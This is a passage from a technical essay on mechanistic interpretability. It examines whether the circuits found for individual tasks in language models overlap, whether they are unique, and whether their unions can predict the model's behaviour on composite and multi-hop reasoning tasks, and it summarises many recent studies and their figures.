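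For each pair of component-level circuits, the researchers also ablated the shared parts and, separately, the parts found in only one circuit. Removing the shared parts caused the largest drop on every task except addition. These pairs included tasks as different as addition and multiple-choice science questions, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that the tasks share an important subroutine. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components. Fourteen were MLP blocks, and one was a head that mostly attends to the start of the prompt whatever the task. For addition, the difference was more informative than the intersection. Removing the parts found only in addition's circuit eliminated 95% of its accuracy, compared with 25% on the other tasks.

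This weakens the case for a shared method in Merullo and colleagues' study less than it might seem, because they counted only attention heads when they compared names with colours, so MLP blocks didn't inflate the 78%. Their circuits for less similar tasks also overlapped much less. But two tasks can also share heads because they produce answers in a similar way. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) raises this problem for two tasks with yes-or-no answers, where reuse could come from a common way of weighing evidence or from a common way of saying "yes". Mover heads have the same ambiguity. GPT-2 Medium also uses four of them to name a country's capital, even though the capital isn't in the prompt.

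The overlap between circuits also depends on the search method. Component-level circuits that two methods found for the same task had an average IoU of only 0.23, whereas circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an average IoU of 0.56. Comparing one method's circuit for task A with another method's circuit for task B would therefore reflect differences between the methods more than differences between the tasks.

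### Forecasting from overlap

The overlap between two tasks' circuits partly predicts whether one circuit can do the other's task. Across nine tasks in GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues found that cross-task faithfulness had a correlation of 0.86 with node overlap and 0.83 with edge overlap. Much of this correlation comes from the extremes, since circuits with almost nothing in common rarely do each other's tasks and nearly identical ones usually do.

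Intermediate levels of overlap are much less useful for predicting how well one task's circuit works on another task. The categories circuit did much better on capitals than the capitals circuit did on categories. Two circuits for comparing numbers, one for prices and one for sequences of years, had a similar node IoU (0.64), but each was highly faithful on the other's task. Overlap between the string-editing circuits was also a poor guide to cross-task accuracy.

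Circuit size explains some of these differences. The categories circuit was much larger than the others, so it was more likely to contain what another task needs. Kisako and colleagues found a similar effect when they gave every task a circuit with 2.5% of the model's edges. Circuits for spelling out "2 × 1 + 3" in words could then partly calculate the answer. When they instead kept the smallest circuit that reached a faithfulness of 0.85, the spelling-out circuits transferred less well, probably because the fixed size had included edges that spelling out doesn't need.

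The best evidence that overlap can forecast accuracy comes from de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*. They gave 13 models the same sums in digits and in words. For each format, they took the 1% of MLP neurons that contributed most to the model's own answers, right or wrong, and measured the overlap with the circuit for digits:

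| Format | Median accuracy | Average IoU with the digits circuit | Correlation between overlap and accuracy across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) |

An IoU of 0.145 means that the English circuit shares about a quarter of its neurons with the digits circuit. Two random sets of this size would share about 1%.

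The overlap also helped predict individual answers. When a problem written in words barely engaged the digits circuit, the model almost always got it wrong. Strong engagement made a right answer more likely but far from certain. This asymmetry makes sense because a model can use the right neurons for addition and still misread "forty-four" or fail to write the result in Italian.

This forecast meets some of the standards that the union studies missed. It applies to the full model, needs no correct answers, and is compared with a baseline. But it doesn't beat the baseline, a simple measure of how uncertain the model was about its next word. In Llama-3.1-8B, uncertainty explained 11.9% of the variation in correctness in English and 20.4% in Spanish, compared with 11.0% and 5.3% for engagement of the circuit. Engagement did add information beyond uncertainty in all three languages. The method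 also requires running the model on the new problems, and both formats ask for the same calculation, so it tests whether an ability carries over rather than whether two abilities combine.

*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) found a similar shared core for symbols, code and word problems. The overlap between the three circuits was highest when each contained only its top-ranked neurons, and it fell as the circuits grew, whereas chance overlap would rise. The two studies suggest that low consistency at the neuron level doesn't rule out a small set of neurons that serve the same operation in several formats.

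### When the intersection is too small

A small intersection can also be misleading. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* kept the task fixed and changed only how common the words were. The model had to copy from earlier in the prompt, producing D after "A B C D … A B C". The study used words from four frequency bands, plus a mixture, in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Running ACDC, the edge-removal search, three times for each combination of model and word set gave 75 circuits.

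In the largest model, most of the difference between the circuits for rare and common words came from the search itself. Two circuits from different frequency bands had an average intersection over union (IoU) of 0.37, close to the 0.39 average for two circuits from the same band. The edges that distinguished one band's circuit also helped on other bands, by 81 to 97% as much as on their own band.

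The researchers then ran two kinds of shared core by themselves. The strict intersection, which keeps only edges found in all five conditions, recovered 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. The majority core, which keeps edges found in at least three conditions, closed at least 99% of the gap between the strict intersection and the full circuit in every model above 70 million parameters. Majority cores also recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy on subject–verb agreement, while strict intersections again did much worse.

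Redundancy can explain why the strict intersection fails. If a model has two routes for one step of a task, either of which is enough, one search may keep the first route and another the second, so the intersection contains neither. Random variation has a similar effect. If each of five searches independently finds a useful edge with probability 0.8, all five will find it only 33% of the time, but at least three will find it 94% of the time.

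Comparisons between tasks usually rely on one circuit per task, so they could miss an entire shared subroutine if the two circuits take different paths through it. Some researchers have deliberately searched for circuits that perform the same task with as little overlap as possible. It would be safer to run several searches on each task, keep the components that appear in most of the resulting circuits, and then intersect the two sets.

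The result again depends on whether the analysis counts components or connections. When the researchers kept every outgoing connection of each component in the strict intersection, instead of only the chosen edges, accuracy rose by 22 to 85 percentage points. In the largest model, it rose from about 12% to about 97%. The shared components could therefore be enough even when the shared connections are not. The accuracy of the full circuits also depends on what replaces the removed parts. With zero ablation, it fell to near chance in the models with 410 million or more parameters.

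To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two rules, copying from the prompt and recalling a memorised pairing. In six models, ablation had already confirmed that the rules used different components. Circuits for different rules had an IoU of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for circuits from repeated searches on the same rule, and the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The tests are therefore probably not the reason the researchers found no specialised circuits for rare words.

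### Which test supports which claim

These experiments use the same word, "shared", for several different findings:

| Test | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Counting shared parts | The search ranks the same parts highly for both tasks | Whether unrelated tasks use them too, and whether they do the same job in both |
| Ablating the intersection | Both tasks need something in it | Whether every other task needs it as well |
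| Running the intersection alone | It is enough for the behaviour tested, given the type of ablation | Whether the full model behaves the same way |
| Running one task's circuit on another task | The circuit contains enough for the second task | Whether the reverse holds, and whether the circuit is simply large |
| Swapping activations between tasks | Both tasks represent some information in the same form at that layer | How the model computed that information |
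| Testing a circuit on new inputs | The circuit still matches the model when the prompts change | Whether it will match on inputs nobody has tried |

Swapping activations is a strong causal test, but what it shows depends on the layer. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports copying the final-position activations from one prompt into another whose words differed in frequency. In all models above 70 million parameters, this made the model give the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time. The swap worked best in late layers, where the model may already have found the answer. This is good evidence that the answer has a common format, but evidence that the model finds it in a common way would have to come from earlier layers.

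The claim should also be no more detailed than the test. Tests of whole heads and MLP blocks can support the claim that two tasks need the same component, but one MLP block contains thousands of neurons that may do unrelated work. Tests of edges can show that the model sends information along the same routes for both tasks, as long as the test keeps only those edges. Tests of neurons allow more specific claims, but the researcher needs to check that the same neurons recur across examples.

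None of these studies ran the intersection of two different tasks' circuits to test whether it performs the step they supposedly share. Names and colours would be a good pair to start with. The 25 shared heads can detect a repetition and copy a word, but they lack the heads that carry information from the first step to the second. If Merullo and colleagues' account is right, the intersection should copy one of the listed names or colours with no preference for the correct one, and score about 50% on names and 33% on colours. When they blocked the content gatherers in the full model from attending to the question, accuracy on colours fell to 35%, which is consistent with this prediction.

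## Many different circuits for the same task

Intersecting the circuits for names and colours makes sense only if each task has a definite circuit. If a search could return any of 20 circuits for each of two tasks, there would be 400 possible unions, and a prediction based on one might not hold for the other 399. Several recent studies suggest that searches can often return many different circuits for the same task.

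### Two circuits with 96 edges in common

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen and colleagues deliberately searched for alternatives. They used DiscoGP, the search for standalone circuits, to find one circuit in GPT-2 small. They then ran it again with an extra penalty for reusing that circuit's edges:

overlap penalty = (sum of p(e) over the edges e in the earlier circuit) / (number of edges in the model)

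Here p(e) is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the new mask favours keeping edge e. Reusing an old edge therefore costs more than using a new one. On name completion, the search found these two circuits:

| | Edges | Accuracy alone (%) | Accuracy of the model without it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit A | 1,158 | 100 | 46.2 |
| Circuit B | 1,289 | 100 | 45.8 |

The two circuits share 96 of the 2,351 edges found in either, an IoU of 4.1%. Chen and colleagues describe this overlap as close to chance. It is very small, but about twice the roughly 46 edges that two random sets of these sizes would share. On eight other datasets, covering grammar and Python code, the paired circuits had an IoU of 5 to 11% and an accuracy of at least 91%.

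The penalty accounts for much of the difference between circuits. Without it, two name-completion circuits from different random seeds had an IoU of 18.5%. Circuits A and B differ mainly in their connections. They share 64% of their components, but each uses about 70% of all components, so they would share about 54% by chance.

### Twenty circuits and three edges

Chen and colleagues then ran the penalised search 20 times on name completion:

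| Circuits found so far | Edges in all of them | Edges in at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 918 | 918 |
| 2 | 213 | 1,654 |
| 5 | 41 | 3,399 |
| 10 | 25 | 4,856 |
| 20 | 11 | 7,382 |

The circuits averaged 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy. Adding circuits can never enlarge their intersection or shrink their union, so the rate of change matters. The final union is eight times the size of an average circuit, but the circuits overlap more than random sets would. Twenty random sets of this size would cover about 14,300 edges and share no edge across all twenty, whereas the circuits' intersection had settled at 11 edges by the sixteenth circuit.

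Those 11 edges alone got over 90% of the answers right. Chen and colleagues searched them for the smallest set that still worked and found three edges that scored 86.7%. These three edges form a chain from the input to the first MLP, then to attention head 10.7 (layer 10, head 7) and the output.

In the full model, removing any one of these edges left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, so no single edge is necessary. Removing any two cut accuracy to about 31%, a loss of about 68 percentage points. Adding up the effects of the single removals would have predicted a loss of at most 0.3 points.

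The three edges do seem to matter as a group. Removing all three from the circuits found earlier cut their average accuracy to 52.3%, and a search barred from using them found no circuit above 80%. Chen and colleagues found good circuits without these edges only after splitting the prompts by word order, so that the right answer was always the first name mentioned in one half and always the second in the other. A circuit for either half could succeed by using position alone, without detecting which name is repeated, so the result is weaker evidence against a common core than it seems.

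The three-edge circuit may also find the answer differently from the full model. *Copy Suppression* (2023) lists head 10.7 as a "negative" head, which suppresses the names it attends to. In the three-edge circuit, no information from the prompt reaches the parts of the head that determine where it attends, so it should attend equally to every word. If "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, the head would then suppress "John" twice as much, and "Mary" would score higher.

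If this explanation is right, the circuit just picks the less frequent name. It would then be unable to distinguish the names in Nainani and colleagues' prompts, where both appear twice, although the full model usually prefers the right one. Chen and colleagues don't report testing the circuit on such prompts. Two circuits with similar accuracy on one task can predict different behaviour on another.

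### A counting argument

Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect many circuits. Their argument assumes that each edge adds a fixed amount to each of the model's output scores, so a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' effects. These sums are then rounded to the nearest multiple of a small number δ. If there are more possible circuits than possible rounded results, at least two circuits must give the same result. For example, there are 252 ways to choose five edges from ten, so if only 100 rounded results are possible, some circuits must share a result. Their scores then differ by at most δ, which is too little to change an answer if the model's top-scoring answer always leads by a wide enough margin. If enough circuits give the same result, some pair of them must also share few edges.

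The argument leaves out the model's normalisation layers and assumes that edges' effects add up. It also assumes that every circuit considered scores close to the full model. The argument relies heavily on this last assumption, because the counting shows only that two circuits agree with each other, and they could agree on wrong answers.

The theorem also guarantees a match only when there are few enough prompts. The proof divides GPT-2 small into 156 removable parts, which gives 2^156 possible circuits. Even if each score could take only two rounded values, 156 prompts with one score each would allow as many results as circuits, and the guarantee would no longer hold. A finer division of the model raises this limit, but the experiments are still better evidence than the theorem.

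### Other signs of non-uniqueness

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, 2025) found that several circuits can reproduce the same behaviour, and that a single circuit can have several interpretations. One response the paper considers is to require only that an explanation help people predict or control the model. For combined circuits, that would mean judging a circuit by how well it predicts the model's behaviour rather than by whether it is unique.

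Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, used questions that take two steps to answer, such as going from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question about the first step only. This usually changed the model's preferred answer from the final one (Scar) to the intermediate one (Simba). Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons.

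On the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough to change Qwen3-1.7B's answer. For some of the questions where all 12 neurons together changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it too. This was true of 3 of 10 such questions for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B. These alternatives were more common when the model was less confident, but Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results.

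The summed effects of single neurons predicted the effects of subsets fairly well (R² of 0.84 to 0.90), but a subset's effect was typically only about 80% of the sum. This is encouraging for forecasts, although these subsets disrupt an answer and don't produce one by themselves.

The choice of method also affects which circuit is found. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) found name-completion circuits in GPT-2 small using 7,561 combinations of published settings, and the median pair had only 4% of its edges in common. Differences in size explain part of this low overlap, because the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, and a 10-edge circuit inside a 1,000-edge one has an IoU of 1%. Among circuits of the same size, 27% of pairs disagreed on whether the early, middle or late layers dominated, compared with 38% for random circuits. Discovered circuits therefore contain real information,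 but two careful researchers could still locate the same task in different parts of the model.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* uses the term "phantom specialization" for circuits that look different but do the same computation. Mahale's circuits don't fit this description well, because their behaviour was almost uncorrelated (a Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 0 is chance agreement). However, a third of them had only ten edges, so many may have been poor circuits.

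### Adding parts can break a circuit

The results for circuits A and B give some reason to doubt the usual hope that extra components do no harm when two circuits are joined. B alone answers every question correctly. Without A, the model still has 31,333 edges, including 1,193 of B's 1,289, but this much larger network answers only 46% of the questions correctly.

This evidence is inconclusive because the larger network lacks the 96 edges that B shares with A. B may need them, since removing three common edges did a lot of damage to other circuits. DiscoGP's completeness term also pushed the accuracy of the network without A towards chance. Running B without the 96 shared edges would help separate these explanations. If B still scored 100%, the other 30,140 edges must be disrupting it. If it failed, A and B would depend on a common core of edges despite their low overlap.

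Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a toy example in which extra parts definitely do harm. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and six parts: v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂, and v₆ = 0. XOR ("exclusive or") gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The network combines all six parts by XOR, so the duplicates cancel and the output is x₂. Keeping only some parts gives:

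| Parts kept | Output | Matches the full network |
|---|---|---|
| v₁ | x₂ | Yes |
| v₁, v₂ | x₁ XOR x₂ | No |
| v₁, v₂, v₃ | x₂ | Yes |
| v₂, v₄ | x₂ | Yes |
| v₁, v₂, v₄ | 0 | No |

The last row is the union of two perfect circuits for the same task, {v₁} and {v₂, v₄}. The two circuits share no parts, and their union always outputs 0.

Hadad and colleagues call a test of faithfulness monotonic if a circuit that passes it still passes after any parts are added. They prove that this holds for a strict test, in which the circuit must match the model over a continuous region of inputs and keep matching when the switched-off parts take any values they could have over a region at least as large, including mixtures of values from different inputs. Such a circuit keeps working when some of those parts are switched on because it already works whichever of these values they take.

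Unions lack this guarantee. If two circuits both met these conditions for their own tasks, their union would keep both abilities, but its behaviour would not be guaranteed on a composite task whose inputs lie outside the tested regions. Certifying a circuit over a region of inputs is also slow. It took about ten minutes for small networks that classify handwritten digits, compared with under a second for an ordinary search. Current verification methods cannot handle the largest models.

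### OR, AND and additive inputs

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang et al., 2025) explains why searches return different circuits by looking at how a component combines its inputs. In the paper's toy model, two attention heads, A₁ and A₂, feed one component. Both heads output 1, except in the additive case, where A₂ outputs 1.5. Ablating a head sets its output to 0.

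They compare two kinds of search. A damage search starts with the intact model and looks for parts whose removal changes the output. A repair search starts with a corrupted run and looks for parts that restore the output. The table shows the component's output and which heads each search finds:

| Type of input | Only A₁ on | Only A₂ on | Both on | Damage search finds | Repair search finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
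| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | One head | Both |
| AND | 0 | 0 | 1 | Both | One head |
| Additive | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | Both | Both |

"One head" applies to searches that remove edges one at a time or learn a mask. Which head they find depends on the order of removal or the mask's starting values. Methods that estimate each edge's effect from gradients, such as edge attribution patching, find neither head in those two cases, because they score each head as if the other were unchanged.

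Set operations can mislead when a task has more than one circuit. If A₁ and A₂ feed an OR, either is enough for the task, so two damage searches may return the faithful circuits {A₁} and {A₂}, whose intersection is empty. Removing only A₁ changes nothing, so a removal test would wrongly suggest that A₁ plays no part in the task.

With AND inputs, two repair searches may return {A₁} and {A₂}, two heads that do nothing separately but work together. Removing either head stops the task, so each circuit also passes the removal test for completeness even though it can't do the task alone. Something like this might explain why the union of the repeat and reverse circuits could echo. The separate effects predict the union's effect only when the inputs are additive, as in 1 + 1.5 = 2.5.

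Chen, Yang and colleagues propose running both searches and comparing the results. They label edges that only the damage search finds as AND, edges that only the repair search finds as OR, and edges that both find as additive. The two circuits need to be about the same size, or the method will mislabel many additive edges. On three tasks in GPT-2 small, removing the combined search's circuits reduced performance more than removing the damage search's circuits. The combined search's circuits also varied less between runs, but were about equally faithful. In the name-completion circuit, AND inputs mostly came from heads with different functions, and OR inputs from heads with the same function.

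These labels could help with combining tasks. Suppose one task needs an edge on and another needs it off. If the first task uses the edge only as one of several OR inputs, the combined circuit can leave it out. Chen, Yang and colleagues suggest this compatibility check but leave testing it to future work. Real circuits can also be more complicated than a single OR or AND gate. In the three-edge example, the model needed any two of the three edges.

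### Components that act only after damage

With OR inputs, both parts are active in the intact model, whereas backup components take on a role only when something else fails. Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 small that don't normally copy the right name to the output but start doing so when the main name movers are ablated. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated one attention layer, another layer compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports the same kind of effect across model sizes and families, though the repair is only partial.

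Negative heads suppress names that the name movers have already promoted. If the name movers stop working, the negative heads attend less to those names and suppress them less, which makes up for part of the loss without any mechanism for detecting damage. *Copy Suppression* attributes 39% of the self-repair in name completion to two negative heads, including head 10.7.

Backup components affect the removal of a circuit more than the union of circuits. Removing a circuit can activate its backups, so the remaining network may do a task better than its components' normal behaviour would suggest. In a union that includes the main components, the backups would probably stay inactive even if the mask kept them.

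*All Circuits Lead to Rome* argues that its alternative circuits are not backups, because they are active during normal operation. But the accuracy tests ran each circuit with about 97% of the model's edges set to zero, so they show what a circuit can do in an extremely damaged model, not what it contributes in the intact one. For example, head 10.7 normally suppresses the names that other heads promote, but on its own it can usually select the right name.

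### Looking for more definite parts

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* describes a method that doesn't assume a task has a single mechanism. The method groups examples by which edges matter for them, then finds a circuit for each group. The study first compared circuits for variants of the same task, such as name completion with two or three people. Both circuits worked on each other's variant in only 43 of 136 pairs. In 86 pairs only one did, and in seven neither did.

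The grouping method was most useful for those seven pairs. It found a clear division in four of them, with different circuits working on different variants, while random grouping found a division in two of the seven. On the other pairs, the method wasn't consistently better than random grouping. Sorting examples also can't show whether the model uses circuit A or circuit B, because both get every example right. The study tested mixtures of tasks but no composites.

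Another approach is to look for parts that allow fewer alternative circuits. Parameter decomposition, developed since 2025, splits a model's weights into pieces that add up to the original weights, and aims to need only a few pieces for any one input. Weight-sparse training instead builds a model in which most weights are zero. Having fewer connections should reduce the number of alternative circuits, but results from these models may not apply to ordinary ones.

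Of these approaches, only sparse training seems to have been tested for recombination. Shi, Ouyang and Qian had to connect their sparse networks' circuits by hand, and in Sheng and Fu's sparse model the union lacked components that composite proofs needed. More clearly defined circuits may therefore make their union easier to specify without making it complete.

Researchers could measure how much the choice of circuit matters by finding 20 circuits for each of two steps and running all 400 unions on the composite task. If accuracy ranged from 5% to 80%, they could learn little about the model from any one union. If nearly all the unions scored about the same, it would matter much less which circuits the search returned.

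## Models that can do both steps but not the two together

Even if a researcher found the one true circuit for each step of a task, the union of those circuits could mispredict the full model, because the model may not combine the steps. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned four language models, including GPT-4o, on facts about invented people, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". The models learned the single facts almost perfectly. When asked which city Russ's spouse was born in, they usually answered correctly if they could write out the steps first. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance, even though their training had included two-step questions and answers about 450 other invented couples.

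### The compositionality gap

This failure is called the compositionality gap. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) measures it on 18 tasks of the form g(f(x)). One task maps a book's title to its author's birth year. The prompt gives ten solved examples, each a title followed by a year, and then a new title, *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas*. The right answer is 1971, the year John Boyne was born. Separate prompts test whether the model can go from the title to "John Boyne" and from "John Boyne" to 1971.

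The gap is the share of examples with a wrong final answer, out of those where the model gets every step right. If a model gets both steps right for 50 books but the year right for only 20 of them, the gap is 60%. For Llama 3 3B, a model with three billion parameters, it ranged from 20% to 100% depending on the task. Larger models and models trained to reason before answering did better on a selection of four tasks:

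| Models compared | Gap in the first (%) | Gap in the second (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B and 405B parameters | 72 | 39 |
| OLMo 2, 1B and 32B parameters | 74 | 49 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and its reasoning counterpart R1 | 41 | 31 |
| GPT-4o and the reasoning model o4-mini | 49 | 18 |

Most of the gain from size came early, and the gap didn't shrink at all between the 70B and 405B versions of Llama 3.

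Across the 18 tasks, the share of examples on which Llama 3 3B got every step right was uncorrelated with the share on which it got the combination right too (r² = 0.00). Multiplying the accuracies of the steps would therefore have been a poor way to predict how well the model did on these combined tasks.

Part of the gap probably comes from the prompts, which never name the task. A model that sees 922 paired with 2044 has to infer the rule "add 100, then double". When Khandelwal and Pavlick put the instruction in the prompt, the gap shrank faster as models got larger, and Llama 3 70B came much closer to closing it. But a gap can remain even when the question names both steps, as it did with the invented couples.

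### Two routes to the same answer

Khandelwal and Pavlick then used the logit lens to look at what happens inside Llama 3 3B when it succeeds. A transformer's final step turns the residual stream into a score for every word in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies this step to the residual stream after each earlier layer and checks how highly a particular word ranks. They recorded the result as one divided by the rank, so first place gives 1 and tenth place gives 0.1.

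On a task that asks for the Spanish translation of a word's opposite, the intermediate answer shows up clearly. If the word is "bogus", "authentic" should rise through the ranking in the middle layers, before "auténtico" does. Khandelwal and Pavlick call this compositional processing. On a task that asks for the birth year of a film's director, the model also produced right answers, but the director's name never became readable along the way. They call this direct processing, because the model seems to go straight from the film, x, to the birth year, g(f(x)). In 82% of examples, the intermediate answer's best score in any layer was either below 0.1 or at least 0.5, so most examples clearly fit one category or the other.

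The logit lens could miss an intermediate answer that the model represents in another form. To test whether the model uses the intermediate answers that the lens can read, the researchers copied activations from German prompts into Spanish ones. This raised the score of the Spanish word for the opposite of the *German* prompt's word, so the model was using the copied intermediate answer. The effects were smaller on tasks about companies, and smaller still on examples that the model seemed to solve directly.

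Which route the model takes depends largely on how it represents the inputs and answers. A model stores a list of numbers, or vector, for each word it can read and another for each word it can produce. For some tasks, adding one fixed vector v to the input's vector gets close to the answer's:

vector of g(f(x)) ≈ vector of x + v

Khandelwal and Pavlick estimated v from 100 examples of each task and tested it on the rest. The better this shortcut fitted a task, the weaker the trace of an intermediate answer (r² = 0.65 across tasks). For four other models, r² was between 0.61 and 0.75, although a different method of reading the layers gave only 0.30 for Llama 3 3B.

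The route is much less useful for predicting whether the answer will be right. Across tasks, the correlation between accuracy and the strength of the intermediate answer was weak (r² = 0.22), and the intermediate answer was often readable when the final answer was wrong. In Yavuz's study of two-step questions, models with one to two billion parameters got at least 19 of 20 right on each single step but only 11 or 12 of 20 on the combined questions. A typical mistake was to stop after the first step, for example by answering "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

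A union of step circuits therefore describes at most one of the two routes. This is an inference, since Khandelwal and Pavlick didn't extract circuits, but it is fairly direct. There is no reason to expect the circuits for "film to director" and "director to year of birth" to include whatever takes the model straight from the film to the year. If their union failed, it would predict failure on a task that the model can do. If it succeeded, it would be using a method that the model doesn't use, so its mistakes would probably fall on different films. A researcher could reduce this risk by applying the logit lens first and trying unions only where the intermediate answer appears.

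With direct processing, a model could also get the whole task right but a part wrong. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) found that models sometimes answered two-step questions correctly despite getting a sub-question wrong. It also found failure rates of up to 18% on two-step questions when both sub-answers were right.

### Where the second step goes wrong

Small models trained on invented facts show why a model can compute an intermediate answer and then fail to use it. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 facts, each linking one entity to another. Every fact appeared by itself in training, and 95% also appeared in two-step chains. The other 5% were isolated facts. After long training, the model completed new chains of ordinary facts perfectly, and it also completed many chains that began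 with an isolated fact. When the second fact was isolated, accuracy stayed near chance.

The failure comes from where the model looks facts up. For a single fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only pass it to the output. From layer 5 onwards, a linear formula could predict the final state almost perfectly. In a chain, the intermediate entity isn't ready until about layer 5, so the upper layers have to look up the second fact. They learn to do this for facts that appear in training chains, but training never requires this for facts that appear only in isolation.

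There is similar evidence from ordinary language models. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (Venuto and Venuto, 2026) reports that Biran and colleagues (2024) corrected up to 66% of failed two-step answers by copying activations from later layers back into earlier ones. The earlier layers could evidently do the second step once they received the intermediate answer.

This is a serious problem for unions. The circuit for a single fact would contain a lookup in the lower layers, but a chain needs the same lookup higher up, because information in a standard transformer can't travel back down to those lower layers. The union of two single-fact circuits could therefore leave out the second lookup, even for chains that the full model gets right.

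Zhang and colleagues largely fixed the failure with a looped transformer, in which the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four, so the model runs the same layers twice. Accuracy rose to 97% when only the second fact was isolated and to 84% when both were. On natural-language data with a more modern architecture, accuracy was 74% and 62%, respectively.

Venuto and Venuto kept the standard architecture and changed only the training data. They showed the model each fact a second time, with a filler symbol that moved the fact to the position where the second step of a chain occurs. Accuracy on chains of isolated facts rose from near zero to perfect. This worked only when ordinary facts also appeared in the new format and the training data still included chains. So two models with the same architecture that have learned the same facts can differ completely on chains, and testing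 them on single facts wouldn't reveal the difference.

Storing facts in the right layers isn't enough for a model to combine them. Balesni and colleagues trained only the lower layers of Llama 3 8B on the first facts and only the higher layers on the second ones, but the model stayed close to chance. If the order of storage had been the whole problem, about half of the chains should have worked even without this intervention, since facts stored at random would be in the right order half the time. None of the models beat chance without it. Perhaps the higher layers learned to respond to "Hay" in a question, but not to a "Hay" that the model had computed itself.

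*Circuit mechanism for compositional induction in transformer* identifies a circuit for composition in a compact transformer, confirms it by ablation, and uses it to edit activations with predictable effects on the output. This is good evidence that such a circuit can support predictions, but the researchers found it by studying the composite behaviour, and a forecast from the parts is supposed to work without doing that.

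### Side by side or one after another

Some combinations are much easier than others. Xu, Shi and Liang (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Have Compositional Ability?*, gave models examples of two simple tasks and then asked them to do both at once. In a separable composite, each task applies to a different part of the input, as when "684 cat" becomes "685 CAT". In a sequential composite, both tasks apply to the same part, as when "( * bell * ford )" becomes "FORD BELL" because the asterisks mean "capitalise" and the brackets mean "swap". These are the results for Llama 2 70B (accuracy in %):

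| Composite | Each task alone | Product | Both, after simple examples | Both, after combined examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalise a word, add one to a number | 99 and 100 | 99 | 97 | 100 |
| Capitalise and swap two words | 100 and 100 | 100 | 37 | 100 |
| Add two number words and capitalise the result | 99 and 99 | 98 | 44 | 100 |
| Two arithmetic operations in sequence | 43 and 90 | 39 | 1 | 12 |

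Only the separable composite came close to the product of its parts. Another separable pair, putting verbs in the past tense and adding one to numbers, got 80%. The last column shows that the model could capitalise and swap perfectly once it had seen examples of the combination, so some of the failures may come from not recognising the task. Capitalising and swapping give the same result in either order, so "sequential" is an imprecise name for that task. A union of circuits is most likely to work on separable composites, because neither circuit depends on the other's output.

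The same contrast appears in much stronger models. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, asked models to answer without writing out any reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 got 85.7% right when it had to recall two numbers, such as an element's atomic number and someone's age at death, and add them. When it also had to name the element whose atomic number equalled the sum, it got 7.3% right. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 89% to 36%. Naming an element from its number is easy for these models, and Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of Greenblatt's single-step questions correctly, so the difficulty lies in using a number the model has just computed.

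Models also struggled to chain recalled facts, though newer ones did better. On two-step questions, GPT-4 got 9.7% right, Claude Opus 4 got 31% and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. For the last two, the prompt ended with the numbers from 1 to 300, which added no information but gave the models more computation before the answer. Without the numbers, Gemini 3 Pro got 46%. No model did much better than chance on four steps. When the prompt contained tables with all the facts, and repeated them, Opus 4.5 did two and three steps perfectly. Looking up a fact in the prompt partway through a chain is evidently easier than recalling it from memory.

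By September 2026, the limit had moved again. Subramani put 24 chained questions to two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and told them not to reason first. Several asked for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname, where the inventor is the one a capital city's airport is named after. The questions differed in how they identified the city (accuracy in %):

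| How the question identifies the city | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name, as Belgrade | 100 | 30 |
| As the national capital farthest downstream on the Danube | 70 | 0 |
| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62 | 4 |
| The same, with Ulm as Einstein's birthplace | 20 | 0 |

Einstein's birthplace is an easy fact, but adding the step of recalling it cut Astra's accuracy from 62% to 20%. Subramani didn't score the steps separately, and the question set is small and informal. Still, Astra seems to manage chains of four or five steps, and Sol two or three.

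Subramani suspects looping is responsible, which would fit what Zhang and colleagues found in small models. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a looped design and that OpenAI researchers said they had limited its extent. Raschka, a machine learning researcher who wrote a detailed explanation of looped transformers, thinks better training methods and data probably matter more.

### Writing the steps down

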